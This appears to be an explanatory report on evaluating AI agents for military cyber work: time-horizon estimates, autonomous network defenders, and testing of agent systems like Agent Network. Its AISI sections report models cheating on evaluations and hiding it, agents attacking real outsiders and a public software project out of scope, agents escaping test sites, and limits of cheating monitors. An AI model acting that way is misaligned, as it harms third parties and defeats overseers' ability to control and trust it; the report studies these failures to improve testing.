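The number of steps a model completes on The Last Ones can't be compared with a score on another range. Time horizons offer a common scale, based on how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. It describes the difficulty of the work in human hours, not how long the model can run.

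AISI calculates time horizons from a separate suite of shorter tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. A common method of calculating a horizon is to fit a curve that describes how a model's success rate P falls as the human time t increases:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply reliability falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks. A buyer who wants reliability should therefore look at the 80% horizon, which in this case is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

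AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes (its 80% horizon), with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but it is unclear by how much. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If a model never fails, the data put no upper limit on its horizon h, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve the testers chose.

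Cheating can distort the figure even more. METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* cites this as a case where cheating significantly affected an evaluation.

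An invented example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. A model attempts 20 tasks that each take people 12 hours. It solves 10 properly, cheats on 6 and fails the other 4. Let β be 0.5, so that reliability falls slowly with length. Rearranging the formula gives h = t × (P / (1 − P))^(1/β), and therefore:

| How testers score the six cheating runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
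|---|---|---|
| As failures | 10 of 20, or 50% | 12 hours |
| Left out | 10 of 14, or 71% | 75 hours |
| As successes | 16 of 20, or 80% | 192 hours |

Counting a cheating run as a success is hard to defend if the shortcut exists only in the test, because an agent that finds the answer in the scoring software has not shown that it can break into anything. Counting the run as a failure is right if the claim is that the agent does what it was told, in the way it was told. But it can understate skill, because the agent might have solved the task properly without the shortcut. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. Models probably cheat more on the tasks they find hardest, in which case leaving them out makes the model look better than it is. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. If there isn't time, a report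 should give the score under all three methods.

Testers first have to find the cheating, which AISI defines as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models in its study tried to cheat in some runs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the sample as 475 runs per model in *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be 67 runs. AISI used another language model to search the records of each run for cheating, and it treats the results as minimum figures because this monitor may have missed some cases.

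Asking the models about their cheating attempts was much less reliable. They did not consistently admit to the attempts, described them as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention them in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the records of the runs behind its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model cheated successfully in those runs. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, has also built software to search its past test records for cheating.

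### Staying within authorised targets

In a military operation, some kinds of cheating can do more harm than inflating a test score. An enemy's supply office may use the same internet provider as a hospital or an ally's embassy, and permission to attack the office doesn't extend to the hospital or embassy. On a range that counts only completions, an agent that reaches the office by going through the hospital still succeeds. Testers should therefore also measure the share of runs in which an agent acts against a system or person outside its instructions.

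AISI obtained such a figure by accident. In July 2026 it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, on an existing range and a new one. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and one of the project's maintainers refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, gives enough detail to work out a rate for each model:

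| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share, with 95% interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (10% to 36%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1% to 15%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% (4% to 15%) | 19 |

The share of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and other material online that agents in later runs found and used. The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow. The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol has about a 2% probability of arising by chance, but that figure also assumes independent runs.

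AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and some that they could not, but OpenAI points out that they didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. Agents also exceeded their scope in some correctly configured runs, so the error is only part of the explanation.

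In September AISI reported on a follow-up simulation designed to measure the behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The filters were off again, but this time the agents had no internet access. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which probably made it more likely to try an unauthorised route. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack when AISI changed the wording to limit the agents explicitly to a list of local systems.

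These percentages aren't comparable with July's, which count any unsanctioned action in a test designed for something else. The September figures count only completed attacks, in a test designed to provoke them. Sol's 3% and 6.3% therefore can't show whether its behaviour changed. Astra and Sol can be compared fairly because both took the same test.

OpenAI's own tests rank those two models the other way round. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Astra's system card also describes it as better at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. AISI's and OpenAI's findings can both be correct, because office work seldom offers much to gain by breaking a rule, whereas an agent that has failed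 to enter a network by every permitted route has a strong incentive to try a forbidden one. AISI's test is more relevant to an armed force considering offensive operations because it is closer to the intended use.

A test of whether an agent stays within scope therefore needs to vary the pressure to go outside it. Testers could make some tasks easy, some hard and some impossible, state the limits clearly in one version and vaguely in another, and place forbidden systems where they would be useful. They also need to vary the reply when an agent asks for permission. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked. Testers should refuse some requests, because an agent that asks is easier to supervise only if it accepts a refusal.

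Doing enough runs is affordable. Ruling out an out-of-scope rate of 1% takes 299 independent runs without a single case, by the first section's formula, which would cost about $50,000 at the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take 2,995 runs and cost about $500,000. Making the runs independent is harder. Testers won't build 299 networks if each takes five months, so they will have to generate variations automatically and check whether agents behave differently from one to the next.

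An agent may also behave differently if it detects that its surroundings are artificial, and more runs won't remove this doubt. AISI considers it the main limitation of the September results. An agent might break rules because no real person can be hurt, or keep them because someone is probably watching, so the tests could overstate or understate rule-breaking. AISI could not establish how far the agents in the July runs understood that they were acting against real people.

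### Safety evidence for the test site

Other tests besides AISI's also reached outsiders in 2026. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during evaluations, after a configuration mistake at a contractor's site. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a case in which the testing company Irregular mistakenly gave OpenAI's models internet access and they broke into a real website.

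A test site therefore needs its own assurance case for the claim that nothing an agent does there can affect anyone outside. AISI could not have supported that claim in July. It had deliberately left the connection open, so its agents did not need to break out of their isolated machines. AISI based that decision on a judgement made when models were weaker, and admits that it did not revisit the judgement soon enough.

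Monitoring was also weak, because nobody was watching the evaluation itself. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Since then, AISI has been adding detailed network access controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its own stricter controls.

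Testers can measure such safeguards before they run a capable agent. They could have a harmless program attempt forbidden connections at random times, then record how many got through and how long the monitors took to react. If 299 varied attempts all failed, testers could rule out a leak rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. That would be good evidence against configuration mistakes, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would contain an agent that looks for gaps the testers did not think of. Human specialists should therefore try to break the containment too, and the site should be able to cut every connection without relying on the software under test.

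Cutting off the internet makes a range less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. AISI ran all of its Zero Energy tests with the internet off, and two models still succeeded in every completed run, which suggests that the loss of realism can be acceptable. Tests of whether agents stay in scope can only be run responsibly on a closed site. In July, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, it would happen in about 25 of the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1% rate.

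## Britain's test method for autonomous network defence

The fastest attack on AISI's hardest range took a little over five hours, and a warship may have nobody aboard who could stop such an attack. An autonomous defender is software that tries to do this. It reads alerts from a network's security tools and identifies which machines an intruder has reached. It can then stop a malicious process, block traffic to part of the network, or restore a machine from a clean copy, which temporarily takes the machine out of service.

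A wrong action by autonomous defence software can do more harm than the intrusion. Suppose malware reaches a computer that a ship's crew use for email while the engine-control server is installing a routine update. The software misclassifies the update as the attack spreading and disconnects the server when the ship is in a narrow channel. The ship loses control of its engines, whereas the malware might only have cut off someone's email. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm from an image detector, but this software will already have acted on its own.

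Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) paid for research on software agents that defend networks autonomously through Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a four-year programme that ended in March 2025. According to its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the development of the agents and placed over 100 tasks, worth more than £20 million, with companies and universities. The defence company QinetiQ built the test environments and evaluated the agents.

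### QinetiQ's method

QinetiQ published an outline of its test method in April 2025. The method has six phases, which QinetiQ does not name in the outline. In each test cycle, the testers identify the main risks of using the agent, gather evidence to estimate them, report the estimates and update them after the next round.

Such a cycle might work as follows for the risk that the defender isolates a healthy navigation server (the figures are invented). In the first round, testers simulate 60 voyages without an attack, and the defender isolates the server in six of them, an estimated rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. The testers find in the logs that all six happened during software updates, so the developers add updates to the training and return a new version. If that version completes 300 voyages with updates and never isolates the server, the testers can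 rule out a rate above 1%. Because the retrained agent is a new test article, they also have to repeat the tests that the old version passed. They must keep some scenarios hidden from the developers throughout.

QinetiQ demonstrated the method on agents from three other companies. It first tested the agents in a simulator called PrimAITE, then tested only the best one in a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. Both environments represented a military communication network with several kinds of user and two kinds of attacker. The testers scored each agent by mission success criteria, which measure how far the users could still achieve their objectives. They compared the network with and without an attack and with and without the defending agent, and checked how well each agent coped with different scenarios.

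The test without an attack is easy to leave out, because a defender seems to have nothing to do. These invented results show why it matters:

| Share of mission objectives achieved | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 98% | 60% |
| With the defender | 95% | 85% |

The defender gains 25 points during an attack and loses 3 points the rest of the time. If a is the share of time under attack, the defender does more good than harm only when 25a > 3(1 − a), or when a is above 10.7%. The crew of a ship that is rarely under attack would do better to switch this defender on only after a warning.

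QinetiQ reports that the move to PalisAIDE revealed gaps caused by differences in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make the agents more robust. It gives no figures, so outsiders can assess the design of the method but not the agents. QinetiQ was independent of the agents' developers, but it had built both environments. A mistake in a simulator can distort an agent's training and its test in the same way. Frazer-Nash reports that Decision Lab, a contractor in the programme, had to make significant changes to PrimAITE, including a less predictable attacker.

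### The CAGE challenges

Public competitions provide numerical results that the programme's own tests lack. The CAGE challenges come from a research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Competitors train a software defender in a simulated network, usually by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a reward after each step and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to a higher total reward.

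The first two challenges used a small office network. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the winner of the first, which trained a separate defender against each of two attackers and a third component to choose between the defenders. The fourth, in 2024, is much larger, and each run lasts 500 steps. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes its five defenders, which protect a headquarters and two deployed military networks. Each defender sees only its own part of the network. Some alerts are false alarms, and some attacks trigger no alert. Some parts of the network matter more in certain phases of the mission.

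The reward in the fourth challenge consists only of penalties, so the best possible score is zero. The defenders lose points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. A team that does nothing scores about −6,600. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison, have published scores of −194 and −130. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) closely reproduced both results in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, with scores of −191 and −131.

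The order of the leading entries is less certain. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues attribute 89% of the variation between its runs to those choices. KEEP's average over 100 runs, the number the challenge uses, has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Only 4.65 points separated first place from second. If both entries were as variable as KEEP, each would have needed about 1,400 runs for that gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

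### Other attackers, other networks

A trained defender has usually trained against only one or two attackers, so facing a new one is a distribution shift. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker with the same actions as the official one but different priorities. It takes full control of machines faster, returns to those it already controls and spends more of its time doing damage. Against this attacker, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. Both lost about six times as many points, although H-MARL stayed ahead. The researchers set the attacker's priorities by hand, and an attacker that searched for the defenders' weaknesses might do more damage.

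Frazer-Nash (2024) reports an experiment in the second CAGE challenge with an attacker that searched for ways to exploit the defender and learned from the results. The attacker initially gained 39.5 points by changing its tactics, but by the end of the experiment it could no longer gain anything. This is encouraging, but it shows only that this attacker's search failed, and a human specialist might still find a way to beat the defender.

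Most agents also can't defend a network of a different size, because they have a fixed number of inputs and outputs for the machines they were built for. Dudman and Bull's agent avoids this by choosing a general action, such as restoring the most compromised machine. A simple rule then finds that machine. Copies of the agent defended all five parts of the fourth challenge's network and scored −2,048, far behind KEEP but better than the −2,825 scored by ordinary agents trained separately for each part. However, the agent had trained on those same five parts, so the result doesn't show how it would do on a new network.

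Simulated attackers usually take turns with the defender, but real attackers don't. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), which Dstl helped to fund, compared fixed and random turn orders in a simple simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines. When the attacker always moved first, defending agents trained with a conventional, detailed reward had an average of 5.7 machines compromised. When the order was random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average rose to 13.2. For agents trained with the best of the simpler rewards, it rose from 0.9 to 4.5.

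### Why a reward is not a mission measure

A reward combines different kinds of harm using weights that the simulator's designers chose. The fourth CAGE challenge deducts a point for each order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the official instructions. This penalty accounts for 41% of the points KEEP lost. In paired runs, KEEP scored 51 points below H-MARL. Rice and colleagues trace 40 of those points to the restore penalty, because KEEP ordered 77 restores per run and H-MARL ordered 37. The gap therefore mostly reflects KEEP's additional restore orders, rather than KEEP letting in more attacks.

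Bates and colleagues looked behind the reward in the second challenge, where the attacker's target is an operational server. They trained one group of agents with the official reward and another with a simple one, which gave a point for each step on which the attacker had compromised nothing and remained among the ordinary users' machines. These are averages per run of 100 steps:

| | Official reward | Simple reward |
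|---|---|---|
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Attacker gains privileged access to that server | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Defender restores that server | 11.91 | 0.38 |

The agents with the official reward were better at preventing disruption, but they let the attacker gain high-level access to the server 25 times as often, so a navy worried about spying would prefer the other group. The restores in the last row matter just as much at sea, because each one interrupts whatever the server was doing. The agents that prevented nearly all disruption by the attacker restored the server themselves about 12 times.

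That kind of behaviour earns a higher reward in the following invented example. Two agents each guard a ship's network for 500 minutes. Each agent loses one point for every minute an intruder controls a machine and one for every restore, which takes five minutes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-minutes under the intruder's control | 60 | 120 |
| Restores of all machines | 30 | 10 |
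| **Reward** | **−90** | **−130** |
| Restores of the navigation server | 12 | 2 |
| Minutes without navigation because of restores | 60 | 10 |
| Minutes without navigation because of the intruder | 0 | 8 |
| **Total minutes without navigation** | **60** | **18** |

Agent A has the higher reward because it restores any machine that looks suspicious, including the navigation server. But A leaves the ship without navigation for more than three times as long as B does. If the captain needs navigation 95% of the time, B passes with 96.4% and A fails with 88%.

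The designers could add a penalty of w points for each minute without navigation. A would then score −90 − 60w and B would score −130 − 18w, so B would lead whenever w is above 0.95. But as with misses and false alarms, the right weight depends on the situation, such as whether the ship is in a harbour entrance or at anchor. Testers should therefore report the minutes of lost navigation separately, along with the longest single outage and what the ship was doing during it. Training still needs a reward, and Frazer-Nash describes a tool from the British programme that identifies agents whose average reward rises even though they are not learning to complete their task.

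### From simulation to a live ship

Before an agent is used outside the simulator, testers should measure its effect on the mission with and without attacks, against attackers and network layouts that its developers never saw. They also need to test the exact copy that will go to sea. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP three times from scratch with a repaired version of its published method, and the copies' average scores ranged from −317 to −190. Scores also depend on settings. A navy might want a predictable defender that always takes the action it rates highest, but KEEP scores −552 in that mode, compared with −187 when it chooses partly at random.

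The next stage is emulation, in which virtual machines run real operating systems and security software. Testers should replay the same scenarios in the simulator and the emulator and compare the results. QinetiQ took only its best agent to PalisAIDE, which can show how much that agent's performance changed but not whether the simulator had picked the right agent. Testing two or three weaker agents as well would show whether the ranking holds. Emulation is slow. If a step takes a minute, 100 runs of 500 steps take almost 35 days on one range, so testers have to concentrate on the scenarios where a mistake would matter most. Human attackers should also try to beat the agent at this stage. Frazer-Nash reported that Accenture would carry out the programme's first such exercise.

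Testers can then move to the kind of equipment used on a ship. In the British programme, BMT and Applied Data Science Partners worked with Dstl to install agents on a realistic stand-in for the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's machinery. Another team put an agent on a drone system, and Frazer-Nash says early field trials "showed successful integration". Integration means that the agent can receive data and send commands, which is necessary but doesn't show that the commands are right.

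On a live ship, the agent can at first run without the power to act, recording what it would have done. If the navy will accept at most one wrongful isolation in 100 days, it needs about 300 days without one to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. Six ships could provide those days in 50 days, but the results would not be independent, because a faulty update that reached all six at once could cause every copy of the agent to make a mistake on the same day. The trial would measure false alarms well, but attacks will probably be too rare to measure how well the agent stops them, so testers would have to stage some in harbour.

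If the agent passes, the navy could first let it take easily reversible actions on unimportant systems, with a fixed list of systems it may never isolate. The crew also need to be able to overrule it, and testing this can go wrong in unexpected ways. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor to the fourth CAGE challenge. The script had access to which machines the attacker held, and it ordered restores. The simulator silently discards any order to an agent still busy with an earlier action. Against the harsher attacker, only 61% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 36% of its orders to H-MARL took effect.

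The researchers at first concluded that H-MARL was much harder to direct than KEEP, because the supervisor recovered 14% of the extra losses from that attacker with H-MARL and 49% with KEEP. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, the figures rose to 59% and 67%. On a ship, the test should therefore record each order from the crew, whether the agent carried it out and how long that took, including orders given while the agent is still restoring something else.

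## Agent Network and test results that expire

The defenders in the British tests choose from a short list of actions, such as restoring a machine. An agent built on a language model can also choose what to read, use other programs and store its earlier conclusions. Its behaviour can therefore change after a test even if nobody changes the software.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme to give commanders a large set of such agents. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors include Palantir, which built Maven Smart System,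 and Lumbra, which makes software that coordinates agents. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and units are meant to share one network of agents instead of building their own tools.

According to the announcement, the agents will not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders will make every decision. But the CDAO describes a wide range of work on its website, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). An agent that only proposes options can still do harm, because a commander is unlikely to choose an option that the agent left out.

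The department also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. As of early December 2026, neither the department nor the contractors appear to have published a test plan, a pass mark or a result. They may well have tested the agents without publishing anything, since results for a targeting system would probably be secret. But the only performance claim in the announcement that an outsider could check is about speed, which doesn't show whether the options are good.

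### Eight assumptions

Richard and colleagues start from that promise in their August 2026 study and ask what evidence could support it. They screened 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice counted if the document explained what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The researchers then worked out what each method takes for granted about the test article. They arrived at eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them:

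| What established tests assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents combine their tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to search |
| The set of connected systems stays the same | New tools, databases and agents join after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Each step depends on the one before, and memory links one run to the next |
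| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory changes behaviour under the same version number |
| The objective stays the same | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts behave alike alone and together | Agents react to text that other agents write |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents leave people less time and more to check |

One of the study's examples shows why the first row is easy to underestimate. An agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that would change support areas, and the other is protecting the main attack, which begins in an hour. A tester who classes both proposals as "move a unit" and samples only one could easily miss the proposal that leaves the attack exposed.

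Richard and colleagues argue carefully, but they inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods and did not test any agents. Classified programmes may already have better methods, and testers often do useful work that is never made public. The study is therefore good evidence of gaps in published practice, but it can't show whether the tests of Agent Network have the same gaps. It also sets aside most of the last row, because measuring human supervision takes experiments with people, like those in the section on Lavender.

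### Repeated runs and long chains

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent helps a headquarters plan a campaign. It works over a long planning cycle, remembers earlier options and delegates to three sub-agents, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Two staffs could give this system the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither staff made a mistake.

Testers can measure this variation by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. The average success rate alone can mislead them. Suppose two planning agents each attempt ten problems ten times, and each succeeds in 80 of the 100 runs. Agent A solves eight problems every time and never solves the other two. Agent B solves every problem eight times out of ten. Staff who use A can learn which kinds of problem to handle themselves, but any plan from B might be bad. However,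 running B again may produce a better plan, while running A again won't help.

Long tasks make small error rates matter much more. By the first section's formula for runs without a failure, an agent with a 99% success rate per step completes 50 independent steps without an error with probability:

0.99^50 = 0.605

The agent would fail about four tasks out of ten. To complete 90% of tasks, it would need to succeed at 99.8% of steps, or make one error in about 475 steps.

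Steps are rarely independent, and the true figure can be higher or lower than 60%. Suppose that all the errors occur in the tenth of tasks that have vague instructions, where the agent gets 10% of the steps wrong. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes far more of the tasks:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^50 = 0.90

An agent that catches and corrects its own mistakes can also do better than the simple estimate. If it corrects four-fifths of them before they do harm, the effective error rate is 0.2% per step, and it again completes about 90% of tasks.

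Dependence between steps can also lower the completion rate. An early choice that is not quite wrong, such as relying on a vague report, may make every later step harder. If the agent's success rate is 99% on each of the first ten steps, 98% on each of the next 20 and 97% on each of the last 20, it completes 33% of its tasks. A tester who tried each step separately, with clean inputs, would have measured 99% for every step and predicted that the agent would complete 60% of its tasks.

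Testers therefore need to run whole tasks and count each run as one trial. Twenty perfect runs of 50 steps contain 1,000 correct steps, but they rule out only failure rates above 14% for the complete task.

### The picture handed from watch to watch

Military testers normally treat a result as valid until someone changes the system, for example by installing a new version. Another scenario in the study shows why this may not work for an agent with memory. The agent maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It decides which sensors to query, and each new watch of officers inherits the picture from the previous one. The agent also passes on its own inferences without distinguishing them from sensor observations.

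In a hypothetical case, radar picks up a slow vessel near a fishing ground at two in the morning. The agent infers that it is a fishing boat and stores that label. The officer who takes over at four sees "fishing boat" on the screen, but the screen doesn't show that no one has seen the vessel. At six the agent identifies a second slow vessel as part of the same fishing fleet, partly because of the first label, and at eight it uses both labels to identify a third. If each inference has a 90% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is 73%, but the three labels look equally certain to the officer.

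The software's version number stays the same as the agent's memory changes, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the system as it was tested, but the agent could then no longer keep the intelligence picture up to date, which is its purpose.

Testers can measure the effect of memory by giving the same new contacts to a fresh copy of the agent and to one that has been running for two weeks. Two fresh copies will also give different answers sometimes, so testers need to measure how often that happens as a baseline. If two fresh copies differ on 4% of contacts, and the fresh and older copies differ on 15%, memory probably accounts for most of the 15%. Testers still need the vessels' true identities to tell which copy is right, since the older one may have stored useful information.

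To find the cause, testers can alter or delete one kind of memory at a time while keeping everything else the same. They can do this properly only if the software recorded each item's source when storing it. Richard and colleagues think few deployed systems record this. The same record would let the screen mark the first label as the agent's inference.

Corrections also need testing. Suppose an aircraft reports that the first vessel is a patrol ship. Changing that vessel's label does not necessarily change the labels of the other two, or the summary that another ship received an hour ago. Testers can plant a false item, let the agent draw conclusions from it, correct the item, and measure how many of those conclusions change and how long this takes.

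### When the agent changes its priorities

The planning agent can also change its goals. If new intelligence shows the enemy moving towards a bridge, the staff want the agent to give priority to the bridge. But the agent may make the same change because it has misread the commander's intent, and a tester who sees only the new plan can't tell which has happened.

Richard and colleagues review several experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals in long tasks or under pressure. Researchers have proposed measures of this drift, but none is standard.

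A test with matched pairs could separate the two causes. In one version of a scenario, testers add intelligence that justifies a new priority. In the other, they add the same amount of text and the same urgency but nothing that should change the plan. Suppose the agent changes its priorities in 85 of 100 justified cases and 20 of 100 unjustified ones. If one update in ten really calls for a change, then the share of its changes that are justified is:

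(0.1 × 85%) / (0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 20%) = 32%

As with the launcher detector's alerts, most of the changes would be mistakes, because the situations that call for a change are uncommon. The staff could still use this agent if it had to ask before changing a priority, but they would refuse two requests out of three.

### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Engineers usually test parts first and then how they fit together. This saves effort if a part behaves in the assembled system much as it did alone. Conventional parts exchange data in a predefined format, but agents often send each other ordinary sentences, which the receiving agent has to interpret.

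In the planning scenario, each of the three sub-agents may produce a plan that is sound on its own but conflicts with the others. The supply plan might have the brigade crossing a river on Tuesday, while the strike plan assumes that it crossed on Monday. If each plan is sound 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are sound 86% of the time. If the dates clash in a fifth of those cases, the combined plan works only 69% of the time. No test of a single sub-agent could have revealed the clashes. Staff officers might have noticed them when discussing their plans, but the coordinating agent has replaced those discussions.

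Richard and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time from each of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The attackers designed that combination to cause harm, so 43% isn't a forecast for a military planning system, but the experiment shows that models that test as safe separately can be unsafe together.

Testing the whole assembly is difficult because its results vary so much between runs. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than this variation. If a team of agents completes 84 of 100 tasks and a single agent completes 80, the four-point difference has a standard error of 5.4 points. Testers would need about 1,400 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

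The group of agents also grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An eleventh adds ten pairs and 45 groups of three, any of which might interact badly. Testers of conventional software often save effort by assuming that most faults involve only a few interacting factors, but nobody has established that this holds for agents. Richard and colleagues propose reopening approval of the whole system whenever an agent joins, even if that agent has passed its own test.

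### Narrower claims, and whether the methods are ready

No test in the public record could support a claim as broad as "Agent Network gives commanders sound options". Richard and colleagues think testers could support several narrower claims if the methods mature.

They would first limit the mission to a declared envelope, like the one for image detectors in the section on Project Maven. The claim might be that an agent drafts supply plans for one brigade, using six named databases, in sessions of up to 12 hours, and has no power to issue orders. Developers of self-driving cars set similar limits on roads, weather and speeds. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance, because an enemy who learns the limits can try to push the agent outside them. But the method is ready for the limits that software can enforce, such as the list of databases and the length of a session.

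Testers would also judge all the steps an agent took to reach its answer. An agent can recommend the right route after consulting an out-of-date map that happened to be correct, and a tester who looks only at the answer would give it full marks. Software can easily check some rules about these steps, such as a rule that the agent must look up a unit's position within the hour before it proposes moving the unit. Whether the agent gave a report the right weight is a matter of judgement, and people would need a very long time to read through the steps behind thousands of answers.

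Language models can read the paths much faster, but they are not yet dependable judges. In the first benchmark with expert-labelled agent paths, no model judged every type of task well. The verdicts also changed when testers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. In another study, altering agents' written reasoning but not their actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use such judges to select paths for people to examine, not to certify a system.

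Constraints enforced at run time are closer to ordinary engineering. A conventional program sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any proposed action that breaks a written rule. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. A rule against deleting records would have stopped it, and run-time constraints would also stop some of the out-of-scope actions that AISI observed. Testers can examine the checking program with established methods because its behaviour doesn't depend on learned weights. But rules work only for what someone can state precisely, such as "never write to the tasking database", so an instruction like "follow the commander's intent" is hard to enforce this way.

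The last of the four claims is that an agent's results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. Testers could measure this today with only repeated runs and honest reporting. This claim is the least informative of the four because an agent can be consistently wrong.

Many of the newer methods in the study come from papers that have not been peer reviewed, and none has been validated in military command and control. A buyer could demand enforced limits and repeated runs now, but should treat automated verdicts on an agent's reasoning as experimental.

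### Monitoring in service

Some failures will appear only once the agent is in use, so testing has to continue after deployment. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, already does something like this with a separate set of agents. Its commander says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that people check the agents' work daily, retrain them when necessary and gradually let them do more on their own. For now, a person remains involved in everything the agents do. The command does not appear to have published what an agent has to achieve before it gets more freedom.

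A statistical rule can make such decisions less dependent on impressions. Suppose tests put an agent's error rate at 2%, and its users want to know quickly if the rate rises to 6%. Each day, staff check a random sample of its outputs. They could wait for a fixed number of results, but a cumulative sum test, which factories use to spot machines going out of adjustment, updates after every output. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

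- for an error, add ln(0.06 / 0.02) = 1.10
- for a correct output, subtract ln(0.98 / 0.94) = 0.042
- if the score falls below zero, reset it to zero
- if it reaches 3.3, raise the alarm

The amounts depend on how likely each result is at an error rate of 6% compared with 2%. An error is three times as likely at 6%, so it raises the score a lot. A correct output is only slightly less likely, so it lowers the score a little. The score never falls below zero, so months of good work can't hide a sudden decline.

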